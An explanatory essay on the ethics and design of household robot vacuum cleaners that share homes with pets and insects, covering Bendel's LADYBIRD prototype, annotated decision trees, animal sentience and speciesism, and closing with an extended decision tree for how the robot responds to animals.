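# How household robots should treat the animals in a home, and who should set their moral rules

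## Robots and animals in the same home

Household robots do domestic work with little or no supervision, and most of them clean floors. Many of the homes they work in also have animals, such as cats, dogs, reptiles in terrariums, and insects and spiders that have wandered in. A robot can frighten, injure or kill these animals. Designing one that does less harm is partly an engineering problem and partly an ethical one, because people disagree about which animals matter and how much cleaning they would give up to protect them.

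*Automated helpers continue to conquer German households* (2025), an article from gfu, a German trade body for consumer electronics, reports that robot vacuum cleaners often run when the residents are out. An owner might leave a flat for work on a weekday morning with the robot set to start at ten, while a cat sleeps on the living-room rug, a lizard that escaped its terrarium overnight sits against the skirting board in the hall, and a ladybird crosses the floor by the balcony door. The robot would reach all three before the morning was over, with nobody there to pick up the robot or the animals.

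Oliver Bendel, a professor at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, has written about cases like these for more than a decade. In *LADYBIRD*, a paper on a vacuum cleaner meant to spare useful insects, Bendel (2017) points out that small animals get lost indoors and cannot flee fast enough, and that an escaped lizard or snake may be hurt and unable to move away. He wants the robot to stop in front of such an animal and, if necessary, tell the user "when he or she is present", but in the flat at ten o'clock the user is away.

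### How a robot vacuum cleaner works

The usual machine is a flat disc, about 35 centimetres across and 10 high. It has a motorised wheel on each side and can spin on the spot by turning the two in opposite directions. A slot on the underside holds a rotating roller. A small side brush reaches past the rim and flicks dirt from the edges of the room into the slot's path, then the roller lifts the dirt and a fan draws it into a bin.

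To cover a room without going over the same patch repeatedly, the robot needs a map and its own position on it. Many models carry a laser rangefinder in a small turret on the lid. The laser turns several times a second and measures the distance to whatever its beam hits in each direction. Software compares each sweep with the previous ones to calculate how far the robot has moved, and adds any newly detected walls and furniture to the map. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping. Other models do it with a camera that tracks fixed features of the room. Both kinds also count wheel turns to help estimate movement between readings. The finished map is a grid whose cells are marked free, blocked or unknown. The robot typically drives along the walls first, then up and down the free cells in parallel lanes, then back to its charger.

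Bendel described much of this in 2017. At that time, the more advanced devices scanned a whole apartment, cameras and ultrasound sensors were more or less standard, and some models had infrared lamps for seeing in the dark. The main change since then has been in the software that interprets the images. *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), by the market researcher IDC, lists obstacle avoidance by "scene understanding", path planning and stain detection among the tasks that AI is transforming.

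The robot's turret laser sweeps a single horizontal plane at about the height of the lid. A sleeping cat is usually tall enough to cross that plane, so the robot detects a new obstacle and steers around it. The cat's tail, flat on the rug, may lie below the beam and within reach of the side brush. The lizard and the ladybird are far too low for the laser to detect.

For low objects the robot depends on other sensors. Better-equipped models have a forward-facing camera, or project a pattern of infrared light onto the floor ahead and measure how objects distort it. Simpler models have only a bumper, a sprung front edge that trips a switch on contact. This is good enough for detecting a chair leg and usually a cat, although the robot has to hit the cat to detect it. A lizard is so light that it may slide along in front of the bumper, or slip under it, without tripping the switch, and a ladybird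 cannot trip it at all. The infrared sensors on the underside measure whether the floor drops away, as it does at the top of a staircase. An ordinary robot therefore cannot recognise a small animal once it is under the rim, and the brush and roller sweep it up.

Bendel draws the line in the same place, saying that given the size of the suction equipment, a ladybird is at risk but a cat is not. He is right about which animals can be sucked in, but this leaves out fear, which matters for larger animals. A robot may drive a cat out of the room every morning without ever touching it. *An investigation into the encounter between social robots and animals*, a book chapter on social robots and some service robots, describes in its abstract how some animals react to the machines with interest, some with indifference or lethargy, and some with panic.

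### How many homes this concerns

The best-known count of robots comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's umbrella body. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, up 37% from the year before. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers of service robots of all kinds, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. IFR also strongly warns against comparing one year's report with another's. Its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) gave 20.1 million for 2024, so comparing the two reports would suggest growth of 70%, nearly twice the rate IFR reports. In the earlier report, robots for domestic tasks made up 97% of consumer sales in 2024, and the entire count included 536 robots for care at home.

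IDC counts only cleaning robots, including those for lawns, windows and pools, and puts 2025 shipments at 32.72 million. Nearly three-quarters of these, or about 24 million, were vacuum cleaners. IDC sells market research and IFR represents manufacturers, so neither figure is an official statistic, but the two are of the same order of magnitude.

Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) found that 13% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union used smart home appliances in 2024, with the highest share, 19%, among those aged 35 to 44. Eurostat does not count vacuum cleaners separately, but *Use of Smart Technology*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), lists robot vacuums, smart ovens and lawnmowers as examples of internet-connected appliances. The 13% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the use of connected robot vacuums, and it excludes older, unconnected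 ones.

Pet industry surveys suggest that cats and dogs each live in roughly a quarter of European households and a larger share of American ones. If robot vacuum buyers keep cats at the European rate, about six million of the robot vacuums shipped in 2025 went to homes with a cat. This is a guess based on approximate figures, so it shows only that the number is in the millions. Almost every home also has insects and spiders.

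Some newer machines have arms or legs. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Roborock released a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm that picks up socks and other light objects, and manufacturers have also shown models that climb stairs. In principle an arm could lift a lizard out of the way, but it could also crush it, and a robot that climbs stairs can follow a cat to a landing where the cat used to be out of its reach. Humanoid robots would bring further risks, such as a heavy machine falling on a dog, but few of them are near dogs yet. IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, intended for commercial and professional use, and notes that most applications remain specialised and often need a human operator. Even so, 48% of respondents could imagine having a humanoid robot in their household, according to Bitkom's *Smart Home* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry's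 association. For now, the robots that animals meet at home in large numbers are disc-shaped vacuum cleaners.

### Machine ethics and the animals

Machine ethics is the study and construction of moral machines, which are machines built to follow moral rules. The field mainly concerns machines that act partly or wholly without human control, because someone must decide beforehand what they will do in some situations.

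People in the field have argued about whether a machine can have a morality. Bendel suggests using the phrase "machine morality" the way people use "artificial intelligence", to compare a machine with something human without claiming the two are identical. In this sense, a vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds is a moral machine. Somebody judged that ladybirds should not die for a clean floor and wrote that judgement into the program. The robot does not understand the judgement and is not responsible for the result.

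Bendel limits his claim to what he calls simple moral machines, which make adequate decisions in situations that are not very complex. A robot vacuum cleaner fits well because it moves slowly, it has few options (carry on, turn, stop or send a message), and stopping only delays the cleaning by a few minutes and leaves some dust. He contrasts it with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where sorting people into kinds or weighing their numbers would raise severe moral problems. Sorting animals by size, appearance and species seems to him much less of a problem. Many people would agree, but someone who thinks a spider's life counts for as much as a ladybird's would not, so even the simple machine depends on a premise that people can dispute.

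Animal-machine interaction is the study and design of encounters between animals and autonomous or partly autonomous machines. Some descriptions are broader. Robophilosophy's *Fundamentals and Examples of Animal-Machine Interaction* (2026), a notice on a website about robots and philosophy, quotes the announcement of a lecture in which Bendel includes everything from traditional devices, vehicles and farm machinery to networked robots. The announcement treats both the machine's perception through sensors and the animal's perception through its senses as central to the subject. This matters in a flat because a better camera may help the robot detect the cat but won't change what the cat hears and sees when the robot starts up.

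The subject has two roots, the older of which is in computing. In 2011 Clara Mancini published *Animal-Computer Interaction (ACI): A Manifesto* in the magazine *Interactions*. She asked designers to treat animals as users of technology in their own right and to start from the animals' needs, much as human-computer interaction had taught them to do for people. This approach is an awkward fit for robot vacuum cleaners, which people buy to clean floors, because the cats and lizards in the home do not use the machine and are only bystanders to it.

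Researchers in machine ethics were late to consider animals. A publisher's summary of Bendel's work, *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), says that the discipline is primarily about people, and argues that animals need attention because they cannot make informed decisions about a machine or react to it as a person would. Robophilosophy's *Three Months to Go Until ACI 2026* (2026) dates his work on the subject from 2012. The earliest piece on animals that he cites in the 2017 paper is a magazine article from December 2013, whose German title means "I brake for animals too". An article followed in 2014 on driver assistance systems that would recognise deer, wild boar or hedgehogs on the road and brake or swerve if the traffic allowed. By then there were prototypes of mowing machines that worked with drones to spare fawns in the grass, and of wind turbines that stopped when a flock of birds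 approached.

Later designs included a camera drone for nature photography, modelled in 2015, which was to ignore people, avoid flying birds and photograph skittish animals only from a suitable height. Another, begun as a design study in 2014, was a swarm of robotic fish that would collect plastic from rivers and lakes. Robophilosophy reports that Bendel and a student examined the fish in 2015 and concluded that they could interfere with aquatic life and were too inefficient to be practical on a large scale.

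Other scholars approached the subject from animal rights and media studies. Bolinski and Rieger (2021) edited a journal issue, *Multispecies Communities*, that includes an essay by Mancini on animal-computer interaction and one by Hagendorff on animal rights and robot ethics.

In April 2026 Bendel published a short book, *Tier-Maschine-Interaktion* ("Animal-Machine Interaction"), and on 11 August he presented a paper in Dublin, *Towards a Discipline of Animal-Machine Interaction*, which proposes making the subject its own discipline. Its scope is still changing. When the conference accepted the paper, the summary in Robophilosophy's *The Discipline of Animal-Machine Interaction* (2026) referred to the design and governance of "machines that encounter animals". By August the abstract used the much broader phrase "technologies operating in relation to animals". The group involved is also small.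 Bendel chaired the Dublin session in which he gave the paper, and he is general chair of the conference on animal-computer interaction that meets in Switzerland in December 2026. That conference has invited work on animal-machine interaction and plans a special issue on it, so others will be able to test the proposal.

A robot that shares a home with animals raises two questions. The first is how it should behave when it meets a cat, a lizard or a ladybird, including how it should tell them apart and how anyone could check that it does them no harm. The second is who should decide this: the manufacturer, the legislator or the buyer, who might set the robot's rules through a morality menu, a panel of switches for moral preferences. Bendel leaned towards the buyer in 2017, arguing that in many household situations only the individual morality of residents and owners counts, and that the robot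 does what its owner would do anyway. Many people already vacuum up spiders and would find this view obvious in that case. Far fewer would say the same about the lizard, and almost nobody would side with an owner who did not mind what happened to the cat.

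## Deciding which animals count and which harms to prevent

Before writing rules for the robot, its designer has to know what could go wrong and for which animals. One way to find out is to make a table with a row for each animal and a column for each harm, then consider each combination.

Few of the boxes have a documented case behind them. The book chapter on encounters between social robots and animals mentions panic, though it deals mostly with other kinds of robot. Newspapers reported in 2015 that a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea had pulled in the hair of a woman asleep on her floor, and a long-haired cat might be caught the same way. The remaining entries are inferences from how the machine works and how the animals live. They show where to look for harm, but not how often it happens.

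| Animal | Sucked up | Trapped or struck | Fear and lasting stress | Loss of resting places and escape routes | Cleaning fluids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Too big, but long fur or a tail can catch in a brush | Bumps, mainly to sleeping, old or sick animals | Likely in some animals | The robot fits under the sofa where a cat hides | The animal licks residue off its paws |
| Small pets on the floor, such as hamsters | Possible for the very smallest | Feet and tails within reach of the side brush | Likely, since prey animals bolt | The robot may block the way back to the cage | As for cats, with a larger dose for the body weight |
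| Escaped reptiles | Possible for a small lizard or thin snake | Likely if the animal is cold or injured | Possible, but hard to see | The robot drives along the walls, where lizards shelter | Detergent on the skin, chill from a wet floor |
| Harmless insects and spiders | Likely | Wheels and brushes crush them | Unknown | Webs and quiet corners disappear | Soapy water can block an insect's breathing holes |
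| Pests | Likely, and often what the owner wants | As for harmless insects | Unknown | Often a purpose of the cleaning | As for harmless insects |

A robot vacuum's presence is a greater threat to a cat than its suction. The robot's low height may be part of the problem, because it can fit under many sofas and beds, where frightened cats hide. Researchers can measure stress in cats and dogs, but an owner who is at work does not see it.

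Preventing one harm can cause another. Bendel suggests that the robot could try to scare small animals away, and thinks this would work with some species. Doing so might save an escaped gecko from the robot's brush, but it would also distress the gecko, which might then settle behind the fridge, where its owner will not find it.

### How the harm comes about

Some of these harms are accidents, and others are part of what the owner bought the machine for. Coghlan and Parker published a classification in 2023 that separates the two, drawing on David Fraser's work on practical ethics for animals, and they summarise it in *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI* (2024).

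Coghlan and Parker start with intentional harm, which may be illegal or widely condemned, as when poachers use AI to kill endangered animals, or legal and accepted, as when farmers use it to crowd animals into smaller spaces. They divide unintentional harm into direct and indirect harm. They also include foregone benefits, by which they mostly mean harms that people already cause and could use AI to avoid.

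All of these harms can occur in one flat. Somebody who steers the robot into the cat by phone to film its reaction does intentional harm that most people would condemn. An owner who sends it into the hall to get rid of spiders also does intentional harm, but most people accept it. If the robot's brush catches an escaped lizard, the harm is direct and unintentional.

Coghlan and Parker suggest that robot caretakers might harm animals indirectly by estranging people from them and making people care less. A milder version seems plausible for floor cleaning, because a person sweeping the floor would see a lizard, while a person who comes home to a clean floor may never learn that the robot harmed one. An example of a foregone benefit would be the protection lizards miss when a manufacturer trains a robot to recognise and avoid socks and cables but not lizards.

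In their account, harming an individual means making it worse off than it is or would otherwise be. Without a cleaning robot, the household would clean the floor some other way, so the robot should be compared with that cleaning. Comparing it with a floor that nobody cleans would make it look more harmful than it is. If the owner would otherwise vacuum up every spider, the robot leaves the spider no worse off. It leaves the lizard much worse off, since hardly anyone would vacuum up a lizard they could see. Whether it leaves the ladybird worse off depends on what the owner would have done.

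Coghlan and Parker also count the absence of good things as a harm, so a cat that loses its place on the rug every morning belongs in the table even if it shows no distress. They were answering the philosopher Leonie Bossert, who had objected that "do no harm" is too weak and that designers should also look for ways to benefit animals. They agree that benefits matter, but argue that a company whose business is not animal welfare may have no strict duty to benefit animals and still have a strong duty not to injure them. They concede that utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on well-being, may reject this ranking. It seems about right for a maker of vacuum cleaners, since people don't expect a vacuum to benefit their pets.

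### Whether the animal can feel

The table leaves open which animals the designer should protect. People give several reasons for thinking an animal counts morally, and the most direct is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. If an animal can suffer, an injury matters to the animal itself, whatever its owner thinks.

The philosopher Peter Singer and his Princeton colleague Tse Yip Fai base their case for including animals in AI ethics on this reason. Under their principle of equal consideration of similar interests, if a blow hurts a dog as much as it would hurt a child, the dog's pain counts as much as the child's. The two lives may still not matter equally, because a child and a dog have different interests in going on living. Singer and Tse also point out that AI systems affect enormous numbers of animals, mostly unintentionally, and that developers are responsible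 for the effects they could have foreseen.

Singer and Tse give the example of a home robot that bumps into a baby while the parents are not watching. The collision hurts but leaves no mark, and nobody finds out. It would be absurd to call this acceptable because nobody complained, and Singer and Tse think the same is true when the robot hits the family's dog. A dog cannot report the collision and does not normally know that the robot has an off switch. They therefore want the robot itself to detect, record and report the harm. A robot with only a bumper could not do this, because it registers a dog and a chair leg in the same way.

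Few scientists doubt that cats and dogs feel pain. Lizards share the same basic vertebrate nervous system, and most researchers think reptiles feel pain too, although distress is hard to see in a motionless lizard. Scientists disagree more about whether insects and spiders feel pain.

Deciding which animals count depends on the distinction between nociception and pain, which Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* Nociception is the unconscious detection and avoidance of harmful stimuli, whereas pain is an unpleasant experience that often accompanies injury. An insect that jerks away from a hot surface shows nociception, but it may or may not feel anything.

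For a long time, the best-known evidence suggested that insects feel nothing. *Organic Edible Insects*, a review of insect farming, describes a 1984 study in which a locust kept feeding while a praying mantis ate it. The researchers concluded from such behaviour, and from how insect nervous systems are organised, that insects do not feel pain, or at least not as vertebrates do. But the locust's behaviour shows only that one insect did not react to one injury as a mammal would.

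A later study, *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, found that bees touched on one antenna with a heated probe groomed that antenna more than the other. Tending an injured part is one of eight criteria that researchers use to judge whether an animal feels pain. Bees and their relatives already met four others: they have nerve cells that respond to damage, they have brain regions that combine information from the senses, they weigh harm against reward, and they learn from bad experiences. Meeting five of the eight counts as "strong evidence for pain" in this framework, though the experimenters add that nobody can currently be certain that an animal feels pain, even a vertebrate.

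Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, reviewed behaviour that would make sense if pain served to limit injury and help recovery. He found it in crustaceans and insects and, to a lesser extent, in spiders. However, *Edible Insects as Food*, another review, reports no clear consensus that insects have experiences at all, and stresses that having nerve cells that detect damage does not imply being aware of it.

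The evidence is good enough that a designer can no longer dismiss insect pain, but it comes from a few species. Results for bees apply with less certainty to ladybirds, which are beetles, and to clothes moths. By the test of sentience, then, the cat and the lizard clearly count, while the ladybird and the moth are equally borderline. The case for the spider is slightly weaker, perhaps only because fewer people have run experiments on spiders.

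Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a ladybird feels pain might still accept a few minutes' delay to spare it. But this argument has no obvious stopping point. A carpet holds thousands of dust mites, which are arachnids, like spiders. If a small chance of suffering is enough reason to protect an animal, perhaps the robot should not clean at all.

Singer and Tse face the same difficulty with self-driving cars on roads full of insects. They accept that nobody would buy a car that refused to drive, and they aim for improvement rather than perfection. The answer is simpler for a robot vacuum cleaner, which cannot detect mites and could not spare them all without leaving the floor dirty. Whether a ladybird is sentient may be as uncertain as whether a mite is, but sparing a visible ladybird would leave only a little dust behind.

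### Usefulness, attachment and character

Other reasons for protecting an animal have more to do with people. One is that the animal is useful, as Bendel says of insects that keep down pests. Ranking animals by usefulness changes the order considerably. A house spider catches flies and moths in the rooms where they bother the residents. A ladybird on the living-room floor has no aphids to eat unless there is an infested houseplant nearby, so it usually has to be carried outside to be useful again. The clothes moth does damage and is of no use to the household. The cat may catch mice and the lizard will eat insects, but hardly anyone keeps them for that.

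Usefulness cannot be why a cat counts, because nobody thinks a robot may injure an old cat that has stopped catching mice. Usefulness might decide between animals whose sentience is in doubt, but in those cases it favours the spider, which most owners would probably put last.

The more familiar way to rank animals is by their owner's attachment to them. The cat comes first, and so does the lizard if its keeper is fond of it. Bendel notes that an escaped snake or lizard may belong in the apartment. People generally feel some goodwill toward ladybirds, much less toward spiders, and none toward clothes moths. Manufacturers have good reason to consider attachment, because the person who would grieve for the animal is also their customer, and because they can do so without first settling whether insects are conscious.

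Attachment, though, protects an animal only as something the owner values. Bendel himself observes that a robot able to identify what it is about to suck up could also save fallen jewellery and money. On this reasoning, the robot should spare the lizard for the same reason it should spare a ring. A stray kitten from the balcony has no owner to grieve for it, but a blow from the robot would hurt it as much as it would hurt the family's own cat.

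Another reason concerns the owner's character. Immanuel Kant held that people owe animals nothing directly but should avoid cruelty to them, because such cruelty dulls sympathy for other people. On this view, the owner's motive for using the robot matters as much as the animal's species. Leaving an injured cat or lizard under the robot would reflect badly on anybody. Killing clothes moths to save a winter coat isn't cruel, but sending the robot after spiders or ladybirds for amusement is.

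This reason is clearly weak when nobody is home. If the owner never learns that the brush killed the lizard, it is hard to see how the death could harm the owner's character, but the lizard is still dead. A defender of the view might answer that owners already show their character when they knowingly buy a machine that will do this. That answer applies to buyers who had thought about the risk, and many probably never have.

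A designer who considered only sentience would have to treat the moth and the ladybird alike. One who considered only usefulness would protect the spider before either of them, and one who considered only people's attachment to an animal might protect none of the three.

### Sparing ladybirds because people like them

A robot that stops for ladybirds but sucks up spiders could be accused of bias. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert, Tse and Singer (2023) define speciesism as the belief that a difference in species alone justifies giving some animals' interests more weight than the similar interests of others. The favoured species is usually our own, but it can also be one that people keep as pets.

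The paper defends tests that the group published in 2022. In texts that developers use to train language models, the group found that farmed animals appeared mostly near words such as "ugly", "primitive" and "hate", while dogs, cats and parrots appeared near "cute" and "love". Image-recognition models were less accurate with animals in factory farms than with animals outdoors, which the group linked to training photographs that mostly show farm animals roaming free. The same criticism could easily apply to robot vacuum cleaners, although the tests did not cover them and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

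As far as anyone knows, a ladybird and a spider have much the same interest in avoiding a rotating brush. Bendel gives several reasons for sparing the ladybird: many people like it, people in some countries regard it as a lucky charm, it moves slowly, and it eats aphids. His design makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies, to suit owners who want them gone, and he admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach.

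The evidence for pain is weaker in spiders than in insects, but the exception is not based on that evidence, and it also covers flies, which are insects. If the rule exists because customers dislike spiders, a manufacturer probably would not change it even if a new experiment gave strong evidence that spiders feel pain.

Arandelovic replied sharply to the 2022 tests in *Apropos of “Speciesist bias in AI”*, arguing that the analysis was itself prejudicial and its reasoning often fallacious. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, one of his objections was that people choose companion animals for their cuteness, so kind words can be expected near their names, and that such words don't imply higher moral worth. By the same logic, a person could be fond of ladybirds without thinking that spiders matter less.

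Hagendorff and colleagues accept that someone may value an ugly mole rat and a beautiful wild cat equally, but they answer that always praising the same group can help create a belief that it is superior. This argument depends on slow changes in people's attitudes. They would not need it to object to the robot, because the robot's brush kills the spider whatever anyone believes about the spider's worth.

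A better defence of the ladybird robot is that it kills fewer animals than an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which kills ladybirds and spiders alike, and leaves no spider worse off. Singer and Tse accept that commercial products cannot get too far ahead of their buyers' moral views, and they suggest that carmakers begin with animals that are easy to identify. Ladybirds, being red with black spots, would qualify. Singer and Tse also warn that early habits become hard to change, and a manufacturer praised for sparing pretty insects may see little reason to spare others.

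The defence justifies selling such a robot as a first step, but it does not justify treating the ladybird and the spider differently, because people's liking for one of them does not change what the brush does to either. Hagendorff and colleagues do not object to treating species differently where their capacities and interests differ. To draw a distinction that withstands their criticism, a designer could also consider how the animal affects the household.

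### Pests

Clothes moth larvae eat wool, so the household has a real interest to weigh against the insect's. Cockroaches can contaminate food, and Bendel says that some species call for wider measures because they can become an infestation. People can give equal consideration to similar interests without having to live with either insect. They only need a better reason than disgust for killing an animal, which is easy to forget with insects. *Organic Edible Insects* observes that the public sees insects as pests, fears them, and therefore does not treat their welfare as an issue.

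Whether an animal is a pest depends on how many there are and where they are, as well as on the species. Most moths that fly in through an open window do not damage clothing. A single ladybird is harmless, but the harlequin ladybird, an Asian species that growers brought to Europe and North America to eat aphids, crowds into houses by the hundred in autumn. Bendel allows for this when he writes that even beneficial insects can become a plague. A designer would therefore need to consider all three factors, but a robot that detects one small brown moth on a rug has little information to judge by.

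The robot is also ineffective against most pests. Cockroaches hide during the day, when the robot usually runs. Adult clothes moths do not feed, but a female may lay several dozen eggs, so letting one go may lead to more larvae. The robot helps most against moths through its ordinary cleaning, which removes eggs and larvae along with the hair and fluff that the larvae eat. Nobody has to program a decision about animals for this, because the larvae are too small for the robot to recognise.

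A household with good reason to kill an insect still has reason to kill it quickly. A robot vacuum's brush may crush a moth at once, or it may tear off a leg and leave the moth alive in the dust bin until someone empties it. Manufacturers choose brushes and suction power to suit carpets, so whether the moth dies quickly is a matter of luck.

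## Writing rules for what the robot does when it meets an animal

After deciding which animals to protect, a designer must write rules that the robot can follow within about a second, using its sensor data. The best-documented attempt to do this for a vacuum cleaner is LADYBIRD, which Bendel designed to spare ladybirds and other harmless insects.

### The LADYBIRD project

In 2014, Bendel published on his machine ethics website a design study that sketched how the robot would look and what it would do. He followed it with a decision tree in 2015, and in January 2017 his university advertised a student project to build a prototype.

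The design called for three kinds of recognition. A colour sensor measures reflected light to pick out the red, orange or yellow of a ladybird. Pattern recognition then looks for the spots on the wing cases and measures their size and spacing. Image recognition compares the whole animal with pictures of known species, as some nature apps already did at the time. Bendel wanted to combine the three because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. Salami pizza might pass the colour and spot checks, but it should fail the image comparison.

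The colour and spot checks are useful only for ladybirds, and not for all of them, since some harlequin ladybirds are black with red markings. A robot meant to spare animals in general would have to rely almost entirely on image recognition.

Three business informatics students built the prototype under Bendel's supervision. According to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (Bendel, 2019), they assembled a small mobile robot from ready-made modules, adapted the decision tree and programmed its rules in Java. The robot could recognise ladybirds "or similar objects" and interrupted its work when one was present.

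Bendel later described the result as primitive in *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (2022). The students gave the robot a colour sensor but no motion sensor, size measurement, pattern recognition or image recognition, because they had too little time and experience to add them. The robot recognised an "abstracted ladybug", stopped in front of it and sounded an alarm. The team used a woman's cry as the alarm, for reasons unknown to Bendel.

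The prototype showed that programmers can write a rule about an animal into a robot and have a sensor trigger it, but not that a robot can find a live ladybird on a patterned rug or tell one from a red button. With only a colour sensor, the robot might well have stopped for the pizza and driven over the lizard. The prototype also left open what happens to the insect after the robot stops, and whether an owner would tolerate the interruptions. Bendel says its main purpose was to illustrate how a simple moral machine could work, and he accepts that ladybirds on apartment floors are not a pressing problem.

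### How an annotated decision tree works

A decision tree starts with a question, usually a yes-or-no question. Each answer leads to another question or to an endpoint, which is an action the machine can carry out. In an annotated decision tree, the designer also attaches the reasons for each question. In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016), Bendel separates moral reasons, which he makes obligatory, from others such as economic efficiency and safe operation.

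His main example is a car that brakes for large animals and gives special consideration to rare ones. For economic reasons, it does not brake for insects, since a car that did would hardly move in summer. Someone who objects can see exactly where the designer put convenience before the animals.

To build such a tree, Bendel first picks one of the machine's tasks and the goals it should serve. He then lists the possible actions and writes the questions that lead to them. He thinks 10 to 20 questions are manageable, and says the machine must be able to answer each one with the equipment it has.

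LADYBIRD vacuums, and its decision tree begins by checking whether anything is in the robot's path. If nothing is, the robot keeps cleaning. If something is, the robot checks whether it is an animal, because many people think it is wrong to hurt or kill animals, especially harmless and useful ones. If the object is not an animal, other considerations apply, such as whether it is too big to remove.

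If the robot meets an animal, it checks the animal's size, because a ladybird, unlike a cat, fits into the suction opening. The robot stops at once for a small animal but does not need to shut down for a large one. The exception for spiders, woodlice and flies overrides this rule.

Bendel suggests printing the annotations in the operating instructions so buyers could learn which animals the robot spares. He also cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that programmers can inspect a decision tree much more easily than some other forms of machine learning. But this advantage applies only to the rules. If the robot uses a neural network to recognize whether a brown shape on the rug is a lizard, that step remains hard to inspect.

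In the abstract of a later article, *Towards animal-friendly machines*, Bendel (2018) admits that annotated trees have problems and contradictions, but says that they guarantee "well-founded, secure actions". That claim is too strong, because a tree guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same action. If the designer's assumptions are poor or the sensors are wrong, the robot will repeat the same mistake.

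### A cat, a lizard, a spider and a piece of pizza

Suppose the robot has perfect sensors and never misidentifies anything. The LADYBIRD tree can still produce bad results.

The robot removes the pizza if the piece is small enough, because pizza is not an animal. It stops for the lizard, which is a small animal. A thin snake is harder to classify because it may be a metre long and still fit into the suction opening, so the designer has to specify that "small" refers to the animal's width.

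If its rules include the exception for spiders, the robot sucks the spider up. Otherwise it stops, as it would for a ladybird. An exception for all spiders would also cover a young tarantula that has escaped from its terrarium, and the tarantula's owner may be as attached to it as another owner is to a lizard.

The cat is too large to be sucked in, so the robot has no reason to shut down. It will probably steer around the cat as it would around a chair, but its side brush can still catch the cat's tail or a paw.

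An animal's size doesn't show how afraid it is either. In the installation *Cat Royale*, three cats shared an enclosure with a robot arm for twelve days. *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* (2024) reports that the arm offered them more than 500 games and treats, and that they showed no signs of stress. They mostly avoided touching the arm, and often watched from a high perch before coming down to play. Three cats are too few to show how most cats would react, and a human operator was there to intervene, with an emergency stop available. But the same tree would treat these cats and a terrified one identically, because they are all too big to suck up.

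### Choosing a response

Stopping is one of several things a robot can do when it meets an animal. The drawbacks in this table are inferences from how the machines and animals move, not results from trials.

| Response | Cost to the animal | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stop until someone restarts it | The robot may block an escape route | The rest of the floor stays dirty |
| Wait and check again | The danger returns if the animal has not moved | Cleaning takes longer |
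| Go round | Noise nearby, and a risk that the animal runs into the robot's path | A patch of floor stays dirty |
| Alert the owner | Help may be hours away | An interruption, possibly for nothing |
| Drive the animal off | Fear, and perhaps a worse hiding place | A search for the animal if it is a pet |
| Collect it for release | Possible injury, then confinement | A more complicated machine and a trip outdoors |

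Waiting works well for a ladybird, which will often walk away within a few minutes. A cold or injured lizard may stay where it is for hours, so the designer has to limit the waiting time and specify what the robot does next.

Going round most insects is better than stopping. If the robot keeps half a metre away on all sides, it leaves less than a square metre unswept. But it has to mark the spot on its map, or it could run over the insect when it cleans the next lane.

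An alert makes more sense for a lizard than for a ladybird, because someone has to catch the lizard and return it to its terrarium. Sending a message for every ladybird would annoy most people, and they might start ignoring the messages about lizards too. A message works better than a sound, which is useless in an empty flat. For HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a prototype lawnmower that came after LADYBIRD, Bendel also thought a message to the owner would be useful and a warning tone much less so, because there is often nobody nearby to hear it.

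Bendel has also suggested that the robot collect ladybirds in a separate container so that the owner can release them outside. The robot could then keep working, but he admits that it might injure the insects. Collecting them with its normal brush and suction would expose them to the danger that the rule is supposed to prevent. A gentle gripper might avoid this, but it would cost more than most people would pay to rescue ladybirds.

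Driving the animal away is the hardest response to justify. A short fright might be better than death if the robot could not stop in time, but a slow vacuum cleaner can almost always stop.

### An extended tree

The decision tree below adds questions about trapped limbs, fear and escaped pets to Bendel's. It is an untested example and assumes the robot has a forward-facing camera. The robot's goal is to clean the floor without injuring or chasing animals. M marks a moral reason, E an economic reason and S a reason related to safe operation.

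| No. | Question | If yes | If no | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has a brush or wheel jammed? | Cut power to all motors, let the brush turn freely and alert the owner | Go to 2 | M: another turn could injure a trapped paw. S: stopping protects the motor |
| 2 | Is anything in the path? | Go to 3 | Keep cleaning | E: most of the floor is clear |
| 3 | Could it be an animal? | Go to 5 | Go to 4 | M: a detour round a sock is better than a dead lizard |
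| 4 | Is it loose dirt that fits into the opening? | Vacuum it up | Go round it | E: the owner wants dirt removed, but not jewellery |
| 5 | Is it a cat or dog? | Go to 6 | Go to 7 | M: large pets can suffer from fear even when suction is no danger |
| 6 | Has it moved away from the robot? | Do not follow; clean elsewhere | Go round it at a distance | M: retreat can be a sign of fear |
| 7 | Does it look like an animal from a cage or terrarium? | Back away, stop cleaning this room and send the owner a picture | Go to 8 | M: it may be hurt and unable to get home |
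| 8 | Is it on the list of pests? | Keep cleaning | Go to 9 | M and E: some insects cause damage that may justify killing them |
| 9 | Is there room to go round? | Keep half a metre away and mark the spot | Wait two minutes and check again; after three checks, clean elsewhere | M: the animal gets time to leave. E: the robot still finishes its work |

Without the limit of three checks, the robot could wait all day for an insect that never moves. Bendel advises designers to look for such loops, and for dead ends, before they use a tree.

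In the flat at ten in the morning, the robot would go round the sleeping cat. If the cat got up and went under the sofa, the robot would not follow it. On meeting the lizard in the hall, the robot would back away and send the owner a picture, and the owner could ask a neighbour to look for the lizard. The robot would leave a small patch of floor by the balcony door uncleaned to avoid the ladybird. It would treat a house spider the same way unless spiders were on the list of pests. It would vacuum up a crumb of pizza.

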